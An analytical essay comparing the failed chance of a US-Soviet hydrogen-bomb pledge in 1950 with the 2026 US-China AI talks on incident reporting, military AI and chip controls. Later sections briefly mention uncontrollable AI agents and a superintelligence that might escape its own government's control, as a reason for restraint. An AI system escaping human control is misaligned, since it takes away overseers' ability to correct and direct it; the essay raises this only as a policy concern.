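Setting an example also requires no response from the rival. If the Americans had stopped, Stalin could have let his own physicists continue their calculations and taken his time deciding whether to follow. Fermi and Rabi's pledge would have required an answer, and refusing would have been awkward for a government that publicly supported banning atomic weapons. In March 1950 a Soviet-backed peace movement launched the Stockholm Appeal, a worldwide petition for such a ban.

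The United States had already sought a treaty to control nuclear weapons. In June 1946 its delegate, the financier Bernard Baruch, proposed to the United Nations that an international agency own or manage every dangerous part of the nuclear industry in every country. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. Soviet diplomats objected that the Americans would meanwhile keep their bombs and the knowledge of how to make them, while an agency full of America's friends supervised Soviet plants. One of them, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, in which every country would first ban the bomb and destroy its stocks within three months. The Soviet Union abstained when the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan that December, and later vetoed it in the Security Council.

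The Fermi–Rabi pledge avoided much of this quarrel. It needed no foreign inspectors on Soviet territory, and neither country yet had a Super to give up. A suspicious Soviet official could still have objected that the Americans had far more atomic bombs and were offering to stop the competition while they were ahead. In Washington, the difficulty was that the pledge was less binding than the existing American proposal. According to Bundy, Oppenheimer warned the diplomat George Kennan that any such plan would cause too much dissent inside the government to win approval in time.

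### Soviet work before Truman's decision

Soviet physicists had been thinking about a hydrogen bomb for four years when Truman made his announcement. German Goncharov, who worked on Soviet thermonuclear weapons, gives the dates in *Thermonuclear Milestones* (1996). In December 1945 Yakov Zeldovich reported to the nuclear programme's technical council on getting energy from light elements, and in 1946 a small group under him began calculations. In March 1948 Klaus Fuchs gave a Soviet agent in London an account of the American Super. The government ordered more research that June, and a second group formed under Igor Tamm. One of its members, the 27-year-old Andrei Sakharov, soon thought of a bomb made of alternating layers of light and heavy elements. His colleague Vitaly Ginzburg suggested lithium deuteride as the fuel. The device the Soviet Union tested in August 1953 used both ideas.

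So American restraint in January 1950 could not have prevented Soviet research, but it might have affected the decision to build a bomb. The Soviet Council of Ministers ordered the construction of hydrogen bombs on 26 February 1950, 26 days after Truman's announcement, and wanted the first one in 1954. The timing suggests that the announcement hastened the order, but Stalin might not have waited without it, because the successful atomic test of August 1949 had also freed people for the next project. The Soviet government's earlier order, in June 1948, had followed Fuchs's report on an American project that few people were then working on and whose design never worked.

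Sakharov later became a dissident and won the Nobel Peace Prize. In his *Memoirs* (1990), he wrote that Stalin and Lavrenti Beria, who ran the nuclear programme, already understood what the new weapon could do and that nothing would have dissuaded them from building it. He thought that if the Americans had abandoned or suspended their work, the Soviet leaders would have seen it as a trick or as a sign of stupidity or weakness. In either case, they would have continued their own work, to avoid being trapped or to take advantage of the mistake.

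Sakharov had no reason to side with Washington's hawks, and he knew the Soviet programme from inside. But he was a junior scientist in 1950, and much like Acheson, he was inferring Stalin's reaction from the character of the regime. He was also judging how Stalin would have reacted if the Americans had stopped alone, so his view is strong evidence against the majority's hope but weaker evidence about a mutual pledge. Still, if Stalin would have suspected a trap in unilateral restraint, he would probably have suspected one in a proposed pledge too.

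### The offer nobody made

Bundy developed the Fermi–Rabi pledge into a proposal for a ban on thermonuclear tests, which would have let both governments continue their theoretical studies. The United States and the Soviet Union later signed a ban on atmospheric tests, in 1963, and it lasted for decades without inspectors. But a thermonuclear test ban could have prevented hydrogen bombs only if it had come before the first successful test.

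In early 1952 Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research during the war, told Acheson that the coming test, Mike, would end the last chance of stopping the hydrogen bomb. Acheson thought the programme had too much momentum to stop, and nobody asked Truman to delay the test to preserve that chance. Galison and Bernstein report that Bush and Conant had already pressed for an approach to the Soviets in 1944, partly because they foresaw the hydrogen bomb, but that Roosevelt preferred secrecy.

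Barton Bernstein examined the events of 1952 in another article, *Crossing the Rubicon* (1989). The question mark in its subtitle, *A Missed Opportunity to Stop the H-Bomb?*, seems right, because although the American government never tried the idea, it might not have worked. Bundy doesn't claim that Stalin would have readily agreed, that a ban would have lasted, or even that a world without thermonuclear warheads would have been better in every respect. He also thinks that a president who gave up the weapon unilaterally and then faced a Soviet breakthrough would have suffered terrible political damage, even if York was right that the United States could have caught up in time. An offer that Moscow had publicly refused would have given such a president some protection.

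If Stalin had accepted, Truman would still not have known whether he meant it. Let s be the chance, before any offer, that Stalin would keep a test ban. Suppose that he would certainly sign if he meant to keep it, and would sign with probability a if he meant to cheat. After he signed, the chance that he was sincere would be

s ÷ [s + (1 − s)a].

If s is 10 per cent and a is one half, Stalin's signature raises the chance that he would hold back only to 18 per cent. If the deal had included foreign monitoring stations on Soviet soil, and a Stalin who meant to cheat would have agreed to them only one time in twenty, his signature would have raised the chance to 69 per cent. Fermi and Rabi's pledge required so little of Moscow that it would have been easier to accept, but acceptance would also have been weak evidence. To learn more, Truman would have had to wait for evidence from the air filters.

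### After Stalin

Edward Teller wrote to Fermi in October 1945 that nobody could prevent the hydrogen bomb if it was possible, and that "all that we can do is to retard its completion by some years". He meant this as an argument for going ahead, but a delay of some years might have mattered a great deal, because Stalin died in March 1953, 37 months after Truman's decision.

His successors were easier to deal with. In March 1954 the new premier, Georgy Malenkov, said publicly that a nuclear war would end world civilisation, although his colleagues soon made him retract it. In 1955 the Soviet Union proposed a disarmament plan that included foreign control posts on its territory. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in November 1958 without a treaty, and the pause lasted until the Soviets broke it in September 1961. In June 1963 President Kennedy announced that the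 United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as others did not, and the three countries signed a treaty eight weeks later.

By then both superpowers had hydrogen bombs. A pledge in 1950 would have had to last three years, until Stalin died, to reach more flexible leaders, and even then its prospects were poor. The Soviet layered bomb was almost ready at his death and was tested five months later. The new leaders, who were fighting over the succession, would have had to call off a test their scientists had spent years preparing.

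The evidence therefore suggests that the answer depends on the date and the method. American restraint alone would almost certainly not have persuaded Stalin to hold back. Asking him to pledge not to build the bomb would probably have failed too, but this is less certain because nobody asked him. After 1953 the Soviet Union was willing to accept some limits on testing, but by then it was too late to keep either country from having the weapon.

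American restraint on biological weapons did fail with Stalin's successors, as Haydn Belfield recounts in *Are you really in a race?*. President Nixon gave up these weapons in November 1969, and in 1972 both countries signed a convention that banned them but provided for no inspections. Soviet leaders assumed that the Americans were ahead and would cheat, and responded by building the largest biological weapons programme in history. They took restraint for a trick, which is close to the reaction Sakharov described. The case also shows that a pledge offers little assurance when violations are easy to hide. A country can develop biological weapons inside a laboratory, but a hydrogen bomb programme eventually requires a test explosion, which is harder to hide.

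Americans haven't always followed a rival's example of restraint either. Mikhail Gorbachev stopped Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985 and invited the United States to join him. Ronald Reagan's government refused, and the Soviets resumed testing in February 1987. Setting an example worked much better in September 1991, when the leaders of both countries already wanted to get rid of their short-range nuclear weapons. President George H. W. Bush announced that he would withdraw most of America's, and Gorbachev answered with similar cuts eight days later.

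### How governments misjudge a rival

American beliefs about the Soviet nuclear programme changed sharply within five months. In September 1949 the CIA still expected the first Soviet atomic bomb in 1953. By February 1950 General Loper feared that the Soviet stockpile might already match the American one, though the Soviet Union had only five bombs even at the end of that year.

Loper's estimate was a maximum. Planners need such estimates to prepare for the worst case, but people can easily mistake them for forecasts. Louis Johnson sent the estimate to Truman with the Joint Chiefs' request for an all-out hydrogen bomb programme, which Truman approved on 10 March.

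*Are you really in a race?* is about mistakes of this kind. Belfield's main cases are Leo Szilard, who helped start the Manhattan Project because he feared a German bomb, and Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND analyst who believed in a "missile gap" in the late 1950s. In 1958 the Air Force and the CIA predicted that the Soviet Union would have several hundred intercontinental missiles by 1960 or 1961, and perhaps as early as 1959. A new estimate in September 1961 put the number at four, when the United States had about forty. Ellsberg concluded that the Soviets had passed up their only chance for a disarming first strike, and that he and his colleagues had misjudged Soviet aims as well as the number of Soviet missiles.

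Better information did not stop the American build-up. Belfield points out that the government kept making missiles after 1961, just as it had kept working on the atomic bomb after learning in 1944 that Germany had no serious programme. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to resign over that discovery. Belfield also blames secrecy, which kept outsiders from correcting the classified estimates.

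A reader complained that Belfield had chosen two cases that supported his view and only briefly mentioned cases that went the other way. Belfield agreed that his essay could not show which mistake was more common, and said he meant it as a cautionary tale. Another reader cited thermonuclear weapons as a real race. That seems right, given that Zeldovich, Tamm and Sakharov were working on a Soviet hydrogen bomb by 1949. The missile gap shows that a frightened government can believe in a race that doesn't exist, but it isn't evidence that Truman made that mistake.

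Belfield worried in 2022 that fear of China would lead the United States into a sprint to build artificial general intelligence, costing perhaps $84 billion a year. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend nearly nine times that on buildings and equipment in 2026, mostly for commercial reasons. The Chinese government can therefore conclude from public information that Americans are racing. China's intentions are harder for Americans to judge. The Chinese government's "AI Plus" plan of 2025 is mainly about getting existing kinds of AI into factories, offices and public services. But the head of Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, said that same year that his company was working towards superintelligence. Americans who look at only the plan or only the company could underestimate or overestimate China's pursuit of superintelligence.

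### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

At talks in Manhattan on 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials that the two countries alert each other to serious AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks did not cover chip export controls. China's Commerce Ministry called the talks the countries' first AI dialogue and described them as part of their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi Jinping visited Washington later that week. On 26 September, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced that the governments would set up a channel for reporting incidents and a continuing dialogue on AI risks and benefits, with the next round in November.

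The White House called its AI dialogue with China the Super Intelligence Dialogue, but Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording. According to Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*, ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the dialogue an "important pathway" for global governance and wanted the United Nations to have a central role.

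By November the governments were discussing accidents, testing and military use. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes Bessent as hoping the two countries would exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. On 19 November Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, and Bessent said afterwards they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement after the talks included this agreement. Two years earlier Xi and President Biden had agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House had put that in writing. The new promise covers more, but TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it.

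The incident channel was also unfinished. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes an agreement "in principle to explore" such a mechanism, whose scope and operation were still unclear. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said that each government would first need a domestic system for companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree on when to notify each other.

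UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that the governments set the next round of the dialogue for 27 November, with Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng leading the work. Neither government seems to have announced a result by early December, if the round took place.

Trump has spoken both for and against regulation. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). He then told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". At a press conference he announced "joint guardrails" and repeated that whoever wins the race wins (Frudd, *Bessent*, 2026). These positions are consistent if he wants rules that prevent accidents without slowing America down, but they are incompatible with giving up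 superintelligence.

Chinese officials talk about cooperation more than Trump does, but they haven't offered to stop either. In July Xi said that AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country". He promised to help developing countries with it and encouraged them to use open-source models, which would spread the technology. When American companies proposed a slowdown in September, China Daily dismissed the idea as a club.

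Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" (*What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). That is a reasonable reading of the governments' behaviour, but it isn't evidence that China would refuse a serious offer, because neither government seems to have asked the other whether it would forgo superintelligence.

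### How China differs from Stalin's Soviet Union

China and the United States have far more to lose from a complete break than the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1949, when Americans sold the Soviets less than $10 million worth of goods. China and the United States now trade hundreds of billions of dollars' worth a year. UDN's *陸貿促會：今年已接待54批美企高管及商界代表訪陸* (2026) reports that a Chinese trade promotion body counted 73 American companies and institutions at November's business summit in Shenzhen, more than from any other economy, and 3,639 Chinese companies exhibiting in the United States during 2026.

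Trade gives the two governments something to bargain with and a reason to keep meeting, but it can also tie AI to other disputes. The first AI talks were part of the trade negotiations, and the current tariff truce expires on 10 January 2027. Washington's promises about AI would be more credible if they didn't depend on trade in goods such as soybeans.

Scientific contact is also much closer now. Soviet weapons physicists worked in secret cities, and an American colleague could not have written to Tamm about his calculations. Chinese and American AI researchers read each other's papers, and Chinese companies let anyone download some of their best models. In 2022 Belfield cited research showing that over 85 per cent of Chinese doctoral students in the United States intended to stay. Such contact makes it easier to find out what a rival is doing, at least until researchers stop publishing.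 But it can also help a follower catch up, and Washington has imposed sanctions on Chinese AI companies for allegedly stealing trade secrets.

Limiting a rival's supply of AI chips has a precedent in uranium. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, tried to buy up the world's supply of uranium ore. He believed the Soviet Union had too little good ore to build a bomb soon, and expected it to need up to twenty years. The Soviets found ore in eastern Germany, Czechoslovakia and Central Asia, and built a bomb in four years.

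The United States has a stronger position with chips than it had with uranium, because chips are much harder to make than uranium is to mine. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that the most advanced chip China can buy under licence is Nvidia's second-tier H200, and that Bessent thinks Chinese chipmaking is "probably many years behind". On 16 November the Commerce Department also restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced chips in overseas data centres. Yet Bessent said that China was ordering few H200s because it wanted to build its own chips. If it succeeds, the United States will have less to offer in exchange for restraint, and inspectors will have to account for new factories.

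The gap between leader and follower is harder to compare. In 1949 the United States had many more atomic bombs than the Soviet Union, but neither had a hydrogen bomb. American companies now lead in AI, but Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted in VOA's report on the incident channel, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A country that believes this has a reason to refuse a pause, though it might urgently want one if it thought it would soon be too far behind to catch up.

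The most important difference is the fear of losing control. Stalin had no reason to think that a Soviet hydrogen bomb might act on its own, so mutual restraint could not protect him from his own weapon. Xi appears to worry about this. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua as reporting that he told Trump they should "ensure that AI remains under human control". Bessent has also listed uncontrollable AI agents among the subjects for the dialogue.

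A government can fear that hackers or careless companies will lose control of AI while trusting its own engineers. Bessent said that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay ahead. Someone who thinks this way wants a hotline for accidents and a faster programme at home. A government has a selfish reason to hold back only if it thinks its own superintelligence might escape. Restraint can then be the better choice even if it distrusts its rival. Neither Xi nor Trump has said that he thinks this might happen to his own country's superintelligence.

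### Offers that freeze the leader's lead

The Soviet objection to the Baruch Plan applies more directly to AI than it did to the hydrogen bomb, because the United States already has a lead to protect. Trump wants to stay ahead of China, and Amodei wants to deny China advanced chips while the democracies slow down. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that an American pause would make China's second place permanent. On 1 December, China's Commerce Ministry accused Washington of trying to suppress Chinese AI with its rules on semiconductors and remote computing, according to World Journal's *美政府示警投資風險 北京：惡意干涉中國內政*.

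A limit's effect on the American lead depends on whether it restricts speed or capability. Suppose China is four months behind and both countries agree to halve their speed. China then needs eight months to reach the current American level, so the lead doubles in time, although the gap in ability stays the same. If both instead agree never to exceed the current American level, China reaches it in four months at its old speed and the lead disappears. Chip controls would delay China's arrival, so the United States would be offering less than equality if it kept them.

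A follower should prefer a ceiling to a slowdown, and a leader should prefer a slowdown. An American offer of a ceiling would therefore be a larger concession, and so better evidence of sincerity, as Soviet acceptance of monitoring stations on its soil would have been. Letting Chinese inspectors into American data centres would also be good evidence, as would promising to relax chip controls once inspectors could track the chips. China could show sincerity by admitting inspectors before the controls ended. Either government can agree to a hotline while giving up almost nothing, so the agreements of 2026 are weak evidence of whether it would hold back.

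Both governments would find such concessions difficult. If the United States relaxed its chip controls first, it would help China build superintelligence if China later broke the agreement, while accepting the controls indefinitely would leave China dependent on American goodwill. Baruch and Gromyko had a similar argument about who should go first. The two governments could avoid this by exchanging small concessions in stages, for example by letting inspectors count the chips in one data centre in each country before either gives up anything larger.
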